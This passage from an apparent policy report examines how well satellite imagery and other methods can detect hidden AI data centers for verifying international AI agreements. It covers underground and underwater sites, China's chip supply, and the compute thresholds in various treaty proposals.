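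For China, a better upper limit is the total computing capacity its companies have, which is about 1.8 million H100e when the median smuggling estimate is added to the 1.12 million in the table. A hidden site could exceed that only with chips from another source, and Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories can't currently make leading AI chips. A site near the limit would also leave Chinese companies with little computing for their own products, which outsiders would probably notice.

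The supply check can therefore help reject extreme claims, such as that China has a secret cluster of 5 million H100e. It can't rule out a site of 100,000 H100e, which would use less than 6% of China's estimated chips.

### Underground and underwater sites

Satellite images may still show the digging when a state builds a facility underground. After an explosion in July 2020 destroyed a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz in Iran, Iranian officials said they would build a replacement inside the nearby mountains. Analysts, including some at the Institute for Science and International Security, used commercial satellite images to track new roads, tunnel entrances and growing piles of excavated rock, but they couldn't see what Iran was installing inside.

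Natanz is better evidence that analysts can follow underground construction at a known site than that they can discover a new one. The site was already among the most closely watched in the world, and Iran had announced the project. Analysts might examine a tunnel elsewhere less carefully and mistake it for a mine or transport project.

A data center would also need a large, continuous power supply and a way to release its heat. Analysts could look for signs of both after the digging ends, just as they could look for power lines and cooling towers at the nuclear plants.

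Governments already use instruments that sense vibrations and other physical signals to detect underground construction, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The sensors generally have to be near the suspected site, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider them useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a whole country.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether a state could hide a data center underwater. Small underwater data centers already exist. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers and 240 kW of power off Orkney in Scotland from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander has commercial ones off Hainan. The paper estimates that 100,000 H100s would need about 150 to 200 MW, at least 600 times as much power as Microsoft's capsule.

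Maintenance would probably be the main obstacle to hiding a large data center on the seabed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many repairs require someone to clean or reconnect a cable by hand, which is very difficult in a sealed capsule underwater. A state could install many spare parts and connections instead, but this would be very expensive.

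Satellites couldn't see an undersea data center once it was in place, and Teague and colleagues accept that it could stay completely hidden while operating. They think outsiders would have a much better chance of finding it during construction. Only about 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the necessary power cables. The shipyards that could make the capsules are also few and well known. Maintenance visits could provide further clues.

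Teague and colleagues conclude that an underground site, or one that resembles an ordinary industrial building, would be easier for a state to build and maintain. Their comparison is reasonable, but they didn't study either option in the same detail, so it doesn't establish how easily those sites would escape detection.

### The role of images in verifying agreements

These limits matter most for proposed international agreements that would restrict the development of powerful AI. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. Satellite surveillance appears in six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. A country can use it without the other side's permission, whereas inspectors need access and getting electricity records requires help from utilities.

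Whether satellites are enough depends on how much computing the agreement restricts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would prevent the development of superhuman AI until it could be done safely. Koopmanschap and Barten list the proposal's monitoring threshold as 16 H100s, 1/625 the size of the cluster they think satellites can usually reveal.

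The same proposal would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. If 1,000 H100s ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would reach that limit in about 29 days:

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds

A building with 1,000 H100s would look much like a hotel or supermarket from above, so satellites alone couldn't enforce this rule.

Other proposals set higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Miotti and colleagues would require licenses above 10¹⁷ operations per second and prohibit clusters above 10¹⁹. Those limits equal about 50 and 5,000 H100e in 8-bit arithmetic. Anthony Aguirre would set both limits ten times higher. Of these four limits, only Aguirre's ban, at about 50,000 H100e, is clearly high enough that satellites can usually reveal a site of that size if nobody is trying to hide it.

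The literature on verification therefore combines satellite images with other methods. Wasil and colleagues' *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, because one method can catch what another misses. It considers methods such as inspections of chip factories, financial intelligence, whistleblower protections and monitoring of electricity use. But adding methods helps much less if they all fail at the same kind of site.

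Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expects satellite and aerial images, including infrared ones, to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Images can show inspectors where to go, and inspectors can then look inside for chips. Suppliers of specialized data center equipment could provide other leads. At declared sites, inspectors could look for hidden rooms full of computers by comparing the building with its design, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear facilities.

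*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates satellite imagery as highly feasible and ready for use in less than a year. It proposes using the images to watch for new chip factories and power infrastructure as well as data centers. It also suggests taking infrared images at different times of day, because a running data center may stay within a narrow temperature range while other buildings warm and cool.

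The Federation of American Scientists report notes that the IAEA already has a team that analyzes satellite images. An AI agency could set up a similar team, but the IAEA can also compare the images with its inspectors' findings and member states' declarations. Without similar powers, an AI agency would often be unable to resolve false alarms.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: ensuring that monitored chips are used within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding existing chips in hidden sites. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the permitted amount of computing falls. Tracking new chips is more promising because so few companies can make them. TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need.

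If every new chip went from the factory to a monitored building, countries would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. That search would get harder with each year the agreement was delayed. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce about 23 million H100e in 2026, more than the world stock in the ownership data that Koopmanschap and Barten used.
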